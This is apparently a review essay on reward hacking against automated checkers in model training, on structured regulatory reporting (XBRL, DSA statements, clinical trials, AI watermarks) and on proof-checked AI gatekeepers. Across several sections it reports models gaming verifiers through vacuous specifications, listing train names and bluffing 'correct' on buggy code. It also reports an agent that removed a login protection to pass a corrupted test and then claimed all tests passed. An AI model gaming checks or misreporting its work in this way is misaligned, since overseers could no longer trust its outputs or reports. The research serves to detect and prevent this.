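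Gaps in a checker's rules do more harm than random errors, which tend to cancel out over many attempts. Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that if a set of tests accepts a wrong program once, it will accept it every time.

### A constant that passed a formal proof

Tan trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write Dafny programs that meet a given specification. A program earned a reward of 1 if Dafny could prove it correct and 0.1 if it only compiled. Programs that changed the specification or switched off verification earned nothing. During training, the average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

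Tan then read the model's answers to five of those tasks. One of them, Cowbell Packing, had a specification that required only a nonnegative number:

```
ensures result >= 0
```

The model returned 0, and Dafny correctly accepted the program. In another task, the model had to calculate how much of a farm remained. The specification contained a helper function, `RemainingFarmArea`, that computed the answer, so the model called it. The safeguards against cheating missed both answers because neither changed the specification.

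The cowbell shortcut would do more harm because its program is useless. A customer could use the farm program, which returns the right area, but the model earned its reward without practising the skill that Tan was trying to teach.

Five tasks are too few to show how much of the reward came from shortcuts. For the next run, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger set of tasks on whether the specification matched the English description, how much of the solution it gave away, and how hard the task was. Filtering on these ratings cut the set from 2,334 tasks to 1,149. On the remaining tasks, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The drop from the earlier run's scores doesn't measure how much hacking occurred in that run, because the filter also removed easy tasks and the new set drew on other sources. Tan raised the share of programs that verified from 9.7% to 31.1% by letting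 the model read Dafny's error messages and try up to four times per task.

### Specifications that rule nothing out

Shortcuts are even easier to find when the model writes the specification itself. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write Dafny specifications for existing programs. A model could take a shortcut here by writing a vacuous specification, such as `ensures true`, which every program satisfies, or `requires false`, which means the program doesn't have to handle any input.

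The reward in SpecRL has four parts: 0.05 for output the software can read, 0.15 if it compiles, 0.30 if Dafny can prove the program meets the specification, and up to 0.50 for ruling out wrong results. With these parts alone, a vacuous specification would earn 0.50, while a meaningful one that Dafny could not prove would earn only 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give vacuous specifications a reward of zero.

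That rule catches only the most blatant cases. To catch weak specifications, the software runs the program on sample inputs, replaces each result with a wrong one, and counts how many of the wrong results the specification rules out. The table compares two specifications for a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. Both specifications apply only to non-empty lists.

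| List | Wrong result | "No number in the list is larger" | "No number is larger, and the result is in the list" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 14 | Allowed | Ruled out |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 100 | Allowed | Ruled out |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 3 | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Empty | 99 | Allowed | Allowed |

Dafny can prove both specifications, but the weaker one earns a quarter of the last 0.50 and the stronger one earns three quarters.

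On a set of contest programs, this training nearly doubled the share of a 7-billion-parameter model's specifications that Dafny could prove, to 10.4%. The average share of wrong results that the specifications ruled out rose from 18.2% to 24.3%. With a rival reward, which checked only whether a specification was at least as strong as an existing reference, that average was 17.6%. References can be weak too. For one search function, the reference ruled out two of eight wrong results, while the SpecRL model's specification ruled out all eight.

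A model can also exploit the tests for wrong results by writing specifications that rule out right results too. When Huang and colleagues removed the reward for a successful proof, a smaller model's specifications ruled out more wrong results, but Dafny could prove fewer of those specifications than before training. The researchers did not separately test the effect of giving vacuous specifications zero reward, so its contribution to the improvement is unknown.

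### Naming the trains instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shortcut in models that companies had already released. Each puzzle in the study describes some trains, their cars and the direction each train is going. The model has to write a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker applies the rule to the same trains and compares the results with the given directions. A model can therefore pass by listing the eastbound trains ("train 0 goes east" and so on) instead of finding a general rule.

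To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars, kept their colors and other features, and checked the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but an answer that just lists the original names fails.

GPT-5 used a shortcut on 4 of 1,000 puzzles, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano used one on 368. GPT-5 mini used none at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high. Shortcuts were far more common on hard puzzles. Some were lists disguised as rules, such as "a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 1_1", continued until they covered every eastbound train.

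Models that the researchers believed were not trained with verifiable rewards used no shortcuts. That alone doesn't show that such training causes shortcuts, because companies often keep their training methods secret. Two open OLMo models that had this training also used no shortcuts, but a later version with more of this training used 13.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one with the original checker and one with a checker that renamed the trains. With the original checker, the reward kept rising after about 250 steps while the score under renaming levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renaming checker, the reward and the score stayed close. Only the checker differed between the runs, so it must have caused the shortcuts, at least for this model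 and this kind of puzzle.

### A faulty checker that did little harm

Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and analysis before running an experiment on ordinary programming tests. Two copies of a small coding model were trained on the same 250 tasks. One was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 per task. The copy with fewer tests received 8.37 percentage points more reward. But after 400 training steps it was only 0.20 points worse on new tasks, and the data make a gap above 0.75 points unlikely.

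During training, 2,821 programs passed the original tests but failed the larger set. About 48% of these were wrong, and the others failed for different reasons, such as faults in the larger set or time limits. Wrongly accepted programs made up a steady share of the rewarded ones from the start, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that training selected existing errors and did not teach the model to exploit the tests. Results were similar for two other small models.

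The type of gap in the checker probably explains much of the difference from the train puzzles. Naming the trains passes the checker on every puzzle, so training can reinforce that one trick. The wrong programs in Zhang's study contained unrelated mistakes on different tasks, so there was no common trick to learn. A larger model or a longer training run might still find one.

### A verdict that nobody checks

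Even the most carefully written tests leave some gaps. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked models whether a Python function was correct or buggy. A model that answered "buggy" also had to give a counterexample, an input that makes the function fail. One function was supposed to return the nth term of a sequence that starts at *a* and rises by *d* each time, a + (n − 1)d, but the buggy version used n − 2 instead of n − 1. For a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2, the right answer is 9 and the buggy version returns 7, so this input proves that the function has a bug.

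The answer "correct" has no such certificate. A passing test shows only that the function works on one input, and a function of two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. A formal proof would cover every input, but it needs a precise specification.

Many ordinary questions also have one answer that can be checked and one that can't. A single appeals court decision fining a lawyer disproves the claim that appeals courts never fine lawyers, but no citation can prove that claim. If developers want a model to give the uncheckable answer when it's true, they have to reward that answer without checking it, so they also reward it when it's false.

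Let b be the reward for "correct", which nobody checks, and r the reward for a counterexample that works. Let p be the model's success rate with counterexamples on buggy programs. When the program is buggy, "correct" always earns b, while trying a counterexample earns pr on average. If k of the n answers in a group say "correct" and the rest try a counterexample, the average reward is

(kb + (n − k)pr) / n

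Subtracting this from each kind of answer's expected reward gives the advantages:

- "correct": b − average = (n − k)/n × (b − pr)
- counterexample: pr − average = k/n × (pr − b)

Training therefore favors honest bug reports only if pr is greater than b, or

pr/b > 1

Below this threshold, the model earns more by calling a buggy program correct, even when it could often have shown the bug. Bottman and Oblomkov call this answer a bluff. Their 3-billion-parameter coding model had p = 0.735, so r has to exceed b/0.735. They set b at 0.3, which puts the threshold at about 0.41. The table gives the model's results after 100 training steps at four values of r.

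| Reward r | pr/b | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 66% | 80% |
| 0.388 | 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.51 | 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 0.817 | 2.00 | 74% | 79% |
| 1.225 | 3.00 | 93% | 45% |

When pr/b was 0.95, bluffing earned only about 5% more reward than trying, yet the model stopped reporting bugs altogether within 20 steps. At 1.25, it also stopped at first but then partly recovered. The simple threshold, pr/b > 1, ignores the correct programs in the training set. Rewarding the model for answering "correct" on those programs also makes it give that answer on buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov account for this with an extra term κ, so the condition becomes pr/b > 1 + κ, with p now weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both answers. For this model, pr/b had to be about 2.1 at the start for honesty to rise immediately.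 The extra term shrinks as the model settles on the right answer for correct programs, which is why the run at 1.25 could recover.

Very high rewards cause the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, the model accepted only 45% of correct programs, although reporting a bug in a correct program never earns a reward. It had learned to report bugs in buggy programs and began doing the same with correct ones. Bottman and Oblomkov estimate that this error begins at a ratio of about 2.2, so a developer who wants to avoid both errors has only a narrow range of ratios to choose from.

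The success rate p can also rise during training, because the checker rewards only counterexamples that work. The researchers tested this on logic puzzles that ask whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. At a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell sharply in all four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85% as p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87. In four matching runs, the software rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start, and honesty collapsed to 1% or less in all four. After such a collapse, a simple classifier that the researchers had fitted to the model's internal activations before training still separated the two kinds of puzzle, so the model could still tell them apart.

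In these puzzles, both answers can have a certificate. A derivation shows that the statement follows, and a complete list of the statements that do follow shows that it doesn't. When the researchers rewarded only valid certificates, the models stayed 90% to 99.5% honest throughout training. This is good evidence for requiring certificates wherever both answers have one. The lists were short, though, because each puzzle had only 20 statements.

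The same arithmetic applies to a model that may answer "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. If the model's answers are right with probability p, answering scores better on average than "I don't know" only if λ < p/(1 − p). With p = 0.701 on school mathematics, the limit is 2.34. When the penalty was four times that limit, the trained model declined at least 99% of the problems, including every one that it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

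Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with a large reward for certificates and cutting it once p has risen. On harder logic puzzles, a model trained this way ended at 78% to 82% honest, while one that had the lower reward from the start ended at 20% to 47%. All their models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and they ran each setting in the coding experiment only once. The threshold is easy to calculate for any model, but nobody has yet shown that it predicts what a frontier model will do.

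### Which remedies work

The best-supported remedy is to change the checker so that a shortcut no longer earns a reward, though developers can do this only for shortcuts they know about. Helff and colleagues did it by renaming the trains. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, describes a similar fix. An agent in training learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code, which confused the language model that judged them, and adding a check on style stopped this.

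Testing a checker before training can reveal some of its flaws. Zhang drew 16 answers per task from the untrained model and looked for ones that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This check predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs during training, with a correlation of 0.80. On the tasks it flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the others. The check did not predict whether the model would get worse, and on average the model barely got worse.

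*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage from flawed checkers directly, using a task with an exact score. A model had to explain why a system allowed or blocked a request by citing the facts that decided it. One flawed checker tested only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, so a model could pass by citing nearly everything. By the end of training, the model scored 0.940 on this checker, while its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In one explanation, it cited eight facts when three would have been enough. Training with the exact checker instead raised the true score to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

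Before training, the researchers had found that the flawed checker preferred the worse of two explanations about 21% of the time. Such measurements, along with whether a checker tended to score too high or too low, helped predict how training would go wrong, but not how badly. The flawed checker did some harm in all ten repeat runs on other software, but less than half as much as in the original.

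These tests can be run on an ordinary computer. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated wrong outputs and ran them through deliberately faulty checkers. One checker for software commands in JSON only looked for the required fields, and it accepted 87% of the wrong commands. Checking the name of the tool reduced this to 75%, and checking the values reduced it to 37%. It fell to zero once the checker also rejected extra fields, duplicate fields and surrounding text. Ray chose both the faults and the wrong commands, so these rates are weak evidence of how checkers perform in real use, but they show that a reward for correct form alone can be given to many wrong outputs.

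A held-out check, which the model never trains on, can show during training that the reward no longer tracks the quality of the work. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with trained verifiers that graded answers against lists of criteria. With a weak verifier, the model's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger verifier, the score kept rising, although a panel of other models still rejected some of the work that the verifier had credited. A developer could stop training at the peak or use a better verifier. Adding a second model to the reward takes more memory and computing, according to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), and the second model is then no longer held out.

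Human review of specifications has the least evidence. It would surely have caught `result >= 0`, but none of these experiments compared training on human-reviewed specifications with training on unreviewed ones. Judging what a checker should have accepted can also be hard. In Zhang's first manual audit of 24 wrongly accepted programs, eight verdicts depended on quirks of the tests. In the next audit, new evidence overturned six of 20 verdicts. The estimated share of truly wrong programs fell from 69% to 48% as Zhang corrected the rules for counting them.

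Software can narrow down what people have to review. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) looks for programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. Agents often cheat on such tasks instead of reporting the conflict. One agent was instructed to keep a login protection but removed it because a corrupted test required the removal, then reported that all tests had passed.

In SpecGuard, one agent writes a Lean specification from the instructions without seeing the tests, and another translates the tests into Lean. Lean then checks whether any program could satisfy both. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the system proved a conflict in 51.1% of tasks with deliberately corrupted tests, and it wrongly cleared 8.1%. The same model wrongly cleared 39.8% when the researchers simply asked it for a verdict. A manual audit found that 52 of 60 proofs rested on faithful translations. The system reached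 no conclusion on 34.9% of the corrupted tasks, so a person would still have to compare the instructions with the tests in those cases.

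## What happened where the law required structured reports?

For more than a decade, some companies have had to fill in forms that software checks. In the United States, listed companies must tag the figures in their accounts, and the sponsors of many clinical trials must post their results in set fields. In the EU, online platforms must file a structured record each time they restrict a user's content. All three rules produced large amounts of data in the required form, but how far anyone could rely on the data depended largely on whether outsiders could compare the records with something else.

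### Tagged company accounts

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) phased in its rule requiring structured financial reports between 2009 and 2011, and the EU followed from 2020. Both use XBRL, a standard for business data. According to *Data and Technology*, a report by the investment professionals' association CFA Institute, the format covers every number in a company's financial statements and some of the text.

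A tag gives software the information that a reader gets from the rest of the table. Suppose a company reports revenue of 4.2 in a table headed "millions of dollars". In the inline version of XBRL, the tag sits inside the same web page that people read, and looks roughly like this:

```
<ix:nonFraction name="us-gaap:Revenues" contextRef="FY2025"
  unitRef="USD" decimals="-5" scale="6">4.2</ix:nonFraction>
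```

The name comes from a standard list of American accounting terms. The context points to an entry elsewhere in the file that identifies the company and the year. The scale is the power of ten by which software multiplies 4.2, here 10⁶, so it reads 4,200,000 dollars without using the table's heading.

If someone types a scale of 3 by mistake, the revenue becomes 4,200 dollars. Arithmetic can expose the error if costs are correctly tagged as 3,000,000 and profit as 1,200,000, because revenue minus costs no longer equals profit. But if every tag in the table has the same wrong scale, the figures still agree, because 4,200 − 3,000 = 1,200. A checker would then have to compare them with last year's accounts, or a person would have to look at the heading.

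CFA Institute (2022) quotes Caroline Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, as saying that users had found material error rates in the tagged data. The errors affected revenue, net income and assets, and some were errors of scale. CFA Institute urged the EU not to repeat the American mistakes.

A correct tag can still be useless for comparing companies. If no standard tag fits, a company can create its own, such as `acme:CloudAndServiceRevenue`. The file is valid, but a program that collects `us-gaap:Revenues` from a thousand companies will miss this company's figure. *The Effect of iXBRL Formatted Financial Statements* calls tags "matching" when companies use them consistently for the same items, and argues that matching tags should make companies easier to compare. The EU also lets companies create tags, but requires them to link most custom tags to the nearest broader standard tag, so software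 can at least identify cloud revenue as a type of revenue.

The SEC hoped that tagging would help ordinary investors, who can't pay people to copy figures out of annual reports, but it seems to have hurt them at first. In the year after the rule took effect, the gap between buying and selling prices widened around the annual reports of the companies that had to comply, and trading fell, particularly in small trades. A wider gap suggests that dealers feared trading with somebody better informed. Small investors probably lacked the software that large investors had for using the tags. The effect seemed to weaken somewhat in later years.

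Inline tagging, which the SEC mandated in June 2018, has a better record. After companies adopted it, their share prices reflected financial information faster, according to the American Accounting Association's *Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the iXBRL Adoption*. The SEC also used the tags. It became more likely to send questions about filings to companies required to adopt the inline format than to other companies, its letters covered more topics, and it replied faster. The increase was greatest when SEC staff were busiest, which is when software would be expected to help most.

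People also used the older files. CFA Institute (2018) reports about 12.5 million user accesses to 5,016 XBRL filings between mid-2012 and early 2015, or about 2,500 per filing. The figures were a reply to politicians who wanted to exempt small companies on the ground that nobody read their files. They don't show what users did with the data.

AI may change who benefits from structured reports. Ariel Markelevich of Suffolk University and colleagues had a language model extract 26 standard measures from 5,000 annual reports, and it did significantly better with XBRL than with plain text or ordinary web pages. The gap was widest for figures in footnotes. This account comes from *With AI, structured data wins the day* (2025) by XBRL International, which maintains the standard and so has an interest in the result. Models have improved since then, and a model that reads footnotes reliably gains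 less from tags.

Companies mostly see the tagging as a cost, according to a study covered by The Accountant, a trade magazine. The study concluded that they could spend less by tagging reports themselves instead of paying vendors, and by using the inline format, which both people and machines can read.

### A database of removed posts

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires hosting services that remove or restrict a user's content to tell the user why. Online platforms must also send each explanation, called a statement of reasons, to a public database that software can read, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The database opened in September 2023.

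A statement has 35 attributes. Some are always required, some are required only after a particular answer, and others are optional. The platform fills in some by choosing from a list and others by writing free text.

Suppose a bakery posts a photo of a cake shaped like a pistol. An image classifier takes it for an advertisement for weapons, and the platform's software removes it without involving any employee. The platform files this record:

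| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Restriction | Content removed |
| Ground | Breach of the platform's terms |
| Rule relied on | Community guidelines |
| Facts | "This content violated our rules" |
| Date posted | 3 May 2026 |
| Date removed | 4 May 2026 |
| Automated decision | No |

Every field in the record has an acceptable entry, but the platform was wrong to remove the photo, gave an explanation that would fit any post, and denied that software made the decision. Fixed rules would catch some other mistakes in a record like this.

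| Error | Can software catch it? |
|---|---|
| The platform leaves the ground blank | Yes, because the form requires it |
| The platform calls the post illegal but names no law | Yes, because choosing "illegal" makes that field compulsory |
| The removal date is earlier than the posting date | Yes, if the validator compares the two dates |
| The explanation would fit any post | Not from one record, but a search may find the same sentence in millions of others |
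| The platform denies that software made the decision | No, though its totals may conflict with its other reports |
| The "weapon" is a cake | No, because the record doesn't contain the photo |

Researchers have looked for the errors in the lower half of this table by comparing many records. *From Reports to Reality* (2025), a study of Instagram, distinguishes comparisons within one report, between reports by the same company, and between successive periods. Instagram alone filed more than 32 million statements in May 2025. Nobody could read them all, but a program can compare their totals with the figures in the company's transparency reports.

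*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examined 353 million statements from eight social media platforms and found widespread inconsistencies. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) partly blamed the form's structure, which leaves platforms wide discretion over how much they reveal. They found some gain in transparency but considered compliance a problem.

*Record Sufficiency* (2026) examined individual entries in the most detail but used the smallest sample. It graded one real statement from each of 25 platforms against ten questions about what a record of a decision should preserve. A language model did the coding and the author checked it. Every published statement identifies the platform and records whether the decision was automated. Only five of the 25 statements had "no" for the attribute recording whether the content was illegal, so a user may not be able to tell whether a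 post broke the law or only the platform's rules. The author doesn't consider the records' limits a defect, because the database is meant to provide large-scale transparency and has to exclude personal data. That exclusion is reasonable, but it also prevents outsiders from checking a decision against the post.

The total number of records is also a poor measure of censorship, because it mainly counts withdrawn product offers. *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a private dashboard built from the database, counts billions of statements and warns that a few marketplaces account for most of them. Google Shopping files hundreds of millions of statements a month for products it removes from its listings.

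Someone with access to a platform's own systems could compare a statement of reasons with the post it concerns. The largest platforms must hire outside auditors, who could do this for a sample of records and find mismatches that validation cannot detect. Zornetta (2026) examines what the auditors reported, including on statements of reasons.

### Clinical trial results

If a drug company runs two trials and publishes only the successful one, doctors will think the drug works better than it does. To prevent this, the US Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors of certain trials to register them on ClinicalTrials.gov and later post the results there.

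*Clinical trial registration and reporting*, a survey of American research organizations, lists the requirements. The sponsor must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant and state in advance which outcomes it will measure and how. It must report the results within 12 months of the final data collection for the main outcome. The results must cover the main and secondary outcomes, deaths from any cause, all serious adverse events, and other adverse events that affected at least 5% of participants.

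If a sponsor registers "pain after six weeks" as a trial's outcome in advance and then reports "pain after two weeks", software or a reader can notice the change by comparing the two entries. The sponsor can't easily tailor the first entry to the results, because it wrote that entry before it knew them.

The law appears to have worked very well for approved drugs. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials behind neuropsychiatric drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2005 and 2014.

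| | Trials before the law | Trials under the law |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 65 of 101 | 41 of 41 |
| Posted results | 10 of 101 | 41 of 41 |
| Not positive, and never published | 10 of 29 | 0 of 6 |
| Not positive, and published with a misleading interpretation | 7 of 29 | 1 of 6 |

The law was not the only cause of the rise in registration, since leading medical journals also refuse to publish unregistered trials. The rise in posted results from 10% to 100% is better evidence of the law's effect, because those journals don't require sponsors to post results. The last two rows are consistent with the idea that a company has less reason to hide or embellish a disappointing trial once its results are public, but they are based on only six later trials, which are too few to establish it.

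Other groups of trials posted results much less often. *FDAAA legislation is working* found results for 73 of 243 trials, about 30%. Many of these trials were outside the law or finished before it, so this isn't a compliance rate. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that the site held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024 and that the law's requirements did not apply to most of them.

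British universities posted few trial results when they had no legal duty to do so. According to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, 1,468 of their overdue trials had no results on the site in October 2020, and only about one in ten did. The tracking data showed only four overdue trials that the American law covered, but the true number was probably higher because the data did not yet reflect a recent court ruling that extended the law to older trials. When the universities did post results, they did so an average of 981 days after the trial ended.

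The effect of enforcement is harder to judge. *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* dates the FDA's power to impose fines to a 2016 rule. The neuropsychiatric drug trials had reached 100% compliance before then, so fines can't explain it. Their sponsors had another strong reason to comply, because each needed the FDA to approve its drug. A university testing an old drug usually needs nothing from the FDA. These studies support a legal duty to report, especially when the regulator also controls something the sponsor wants, but they don't measure the effect of fines.

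Posted results can also omit the main finding. *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* looked at completed trials that compared treatments and had posted results. Only half gave an estimate of the treatment's effect or a p-value for the first main outcome. The others could give figures for each group and still leave readers to work out whether the treatment had helped. Significant results seemed much rarer among the trials that left out the comparison, so the omissions were probably not random. A validator could require the comparison, at least for trials designed to make one.

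The results sponsors do post are fairly reliable. The same article cites research that found posted results largely agreed with the FDA's own reports on the same trials, and earlier work that found them more complete than the journal articles. The FDA's reports provide an independent comparison, which outsiders lack for the pistol cake.

### Machine-readable marks on AI output

The EU now has a rule of this kind for AI itself, the marking duty in Article 50 of the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) gave older systems a grace period, which ended on 2 December 2026. A provider that doesn't comply now risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

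The law doesn't name a method, but the European Commission accepts a voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, as a way to show compliance. Companies that don't sign it have to convince national authorities that their own methods are adequate. About 190 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had signed by the end of July, according to Commission figures.

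The code combines several techniques because none is sufficient alone, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The two main ones are digitally signed metadata attached to the file and a watermark in the content itself that people can't perceive, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media. Providers may also keep a log of their outputs, and they must offer the public a free way to detect their marks.

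Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says that supported image files from Claude carry signed metadata in an open format called C2PA, which any compatible program can read. If someone changes the metadata, the signature no longer matches. But *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a user can easily strip the metadata before posting the file. Missing metadata therefore doesn't show whether AI was involved, though valid metadata is good evidence that it was.

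People often share text without a file, so providers put a watermark in the choice of words. Anthropic and Google both use versions of SynthID-Text. At each step, the software draws several candidate words from the model's probabilities, scores each one using a secret key and the preceding words, and picks the one with the highest score. A detector with the same key recalculates the scores and averages them.

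A simplified version shows how this works. Let the score g be 0 or 1, each with probability ½, and let the software draw two candidates. If they are different words, at least one has g = 1 with probability 1 − ½ × ½ = ¾. If they are the same word, the score is 1 only half the time. With d as the chance that the two candidates differ, the average score of marked text is

½ + d/4

Unmarked text averages ½, with a standard deviation of ½/√n over n words, or about 0.035 for n = 200. If the candidates always differed, marked text would average 0.75, which is seven standard deviations above ½ and easy to detect. If they differed only 5% of the time, as they might in a passage of code, marked text would average 0.5125, which is about a third of a standard deviation above ½ and indistinguishable from chance.

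Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, found much the same with the real method on two open models. In prose, the watermark changed measured quality no more than changing the random seed did. In code, it lowered one model's correctness by three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other's, while detection stayed near chance. The requirement to mark text therefore works worst on the output that is easiest to check by machine, because output such as the payment record for invoice 118 or a formal proof step leaves the model almost no choice of words.

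Many users feared that the watermark would damage ordinary writing. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the threshold is set at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. The tests on open models support this for prose. Outsiders can't test the systems that companies run, though, because no provider has released matching outputs with and without the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues regard this as the main failure. For example, Anthropic states that its watermark doesn't identify users, but a company could in principle give each customer a different key, and no one outside the company could detect this except an auditor with access to the keys.

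The rule has already changed what companies do. *AI Watermarking* (2026) identified only three companies, Google, Meta and Amazon, that used imperceptible watermarks in September 2025. Anthropic now applies its marks worldwide because it has no durable way to limit them to Europe. But different providers' marks don't yet work together, so anyone checking whether a picture came from AI has to try each provider's detector in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to adopt a shared way to direct these queries. IPTC says no existing technique meets all of the law's requirements, which are to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable.

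### Incident reports, training data and safety frameworks

The rules on what AI companies must report about themselves still rely mostly on prose. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. An incident report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved a model used internally. A program could check the date and the answer about internal use. The law also lists the subjects a framework must cover, but it sets no data format, so a regulator comparing two companies' frameworks has to read both.

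The EU has gone a little further with training data. In July 2025 the Commission published a template for the summary that providers of general-purpose models must make public. It has boxes for the types of data, broad ranges for the amounts, and lists of datasets and web domains, but it also includes a good deal of free description. In September 2025 the Commission published a draft form for reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems. These forms make it harder to skip a subject, but unlike an XBRL schema, neither lets software reject an invalid filing.

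In another area the EU has moved away from compulsory forms. Providers of high-risk systems must have a plan for monitoring them after sale, and the AI Act originally required the Commission to write a binding template for it. The 2026 amendment dropped the binding template to give providers more flexibility, and the Commission must now publish a voluntary one by 2 September 2027. The amendment also shortens the entries that some providers must file in the EU's register of AI systems. Providers will be able to fit their plans to their products, but nobody will be able to compare the plans automatically unless providers choose the same form.

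### How AI output differs

The wrong scales, vague reasons and missing comparisons in these databases resemble AI outputs that fit a schema but are still wrong or useless. The remedies are similar too. An auditor can compare a platform's record with the post, just as a program can compare an AI agent's payment with the ledger.

Companies complain about the cost of tagging because employees or vendors have to do it, whereas a language model can fill in 35 fields for the price of a few hundred tokens. Lawmakers could therefore demand far more detail from AI systems than they ever could from accountants. But somebody still has to check the entries, and in the DSA database, software quickly produced more records than people can examine.

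Bad entries are also harder to find when a model writes them. If a platform gives the same explanation for a million removals, anyone can find the repetition by searching for the sentence. A model could write a different, plausible explanation for each removal, even including details from the post, without giving the real reason. Researchers would then lose one of the few signs of a generic entry that they can detect without seeing the post. If developers also trained the model on the validator's results, it might learn to write whatever the validator accepts.

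Liability is the other big difference. A company that files false accounts can face lawsuits and fines, and its managers know this when they approve the figures. An AI system that falsely enters "no" under "automated decision" can't be fined or lose a license, so the law has to hold a person or company responsible, and that party may not have seen the entry. The AI Act does this for marking by placing the duty on the provider, which chooses how the model generates text. It is less obvious who should answer for a false payment record, because the company that runs the agent can check the ledger, but only the developer, who has never seen the ledger, can retrain the model.

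## Who argues for a requirement, and how do critics answer?

Existing laws require AI companies to provide marks, reports and safety frameworks. Some researchers would go much further and let a powerful AI system affect the world only through outputs that come with a proof of safety. The mathematician Emily Riehl has proposed a narrower rule for AI-written mathematics. Both proposals rely on being able to check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it, and most critics accept that this is possible. They mainly disagree about whether anyone can write down what the proof should establish, and about what people lose when they judge work by whether it passes a check.

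### A gatekeeper for powerful AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that people can control AI systems more capable than themselves only if those systems provably meet requirements that people have set. Omohundro describes how this would work in comments on Dickson's critical essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). An untrusted AI supplies a design or an action together with a proof, and a trusted system checks the proof before using the design or taking the action. Necula and Lee's kernel handled packet filters the same way.

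In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a scheme they called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Their verifier differs from a trained model that scores outputs because a checker can confirm its certificate.

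The specification can limit a probability. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, gives the example of a bound on the chance of harm compared with doing nothing. One way to write it is

P_w(harm | action) − P_w(harm | no action) ≤ ε, for every w in W

where W is the set of world models that experts consider possible and ε is the extra risk they accept. Suppose an AI wants to switch off a power line, the chance of a blackout is otherwise 1 in 10,000, and ε is 5 in 10,000. If one model puts the chance after switching at 3 in 10,000 and another at 12 in 10,000, the gatekeeper must refuse, because the second model gives an increase of 11.

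For a physical system, the certificate can be a Lyapunov function, so the checker doesn't have to simulate the system's future behavior. Suppose a controller halves the error x in a grid's frequency every second, and let V(x) = x². V then falls to a quarter of its value every second, so the error shrinks toward zero whatever its starting value. Ammann hopes AI can find such functions for neural controllers, where people have no practical way to write them by hand. But if the world model assumes that a generator never responds late and the real one sometimes does, the grid may fail even though the certificate is valid.

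A law requiring gatekeepers would also work only if nearly every developer of powerful AI complied, since one system without a gatekeeper could do the harm that the others prevent. The people behind the largest public attempt to promote the idea have retreated on this point.

### What became of the UK program

The UK's research agency ARIA backs the program with £59 million, according to its *Safeguarded AI* (2026). The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

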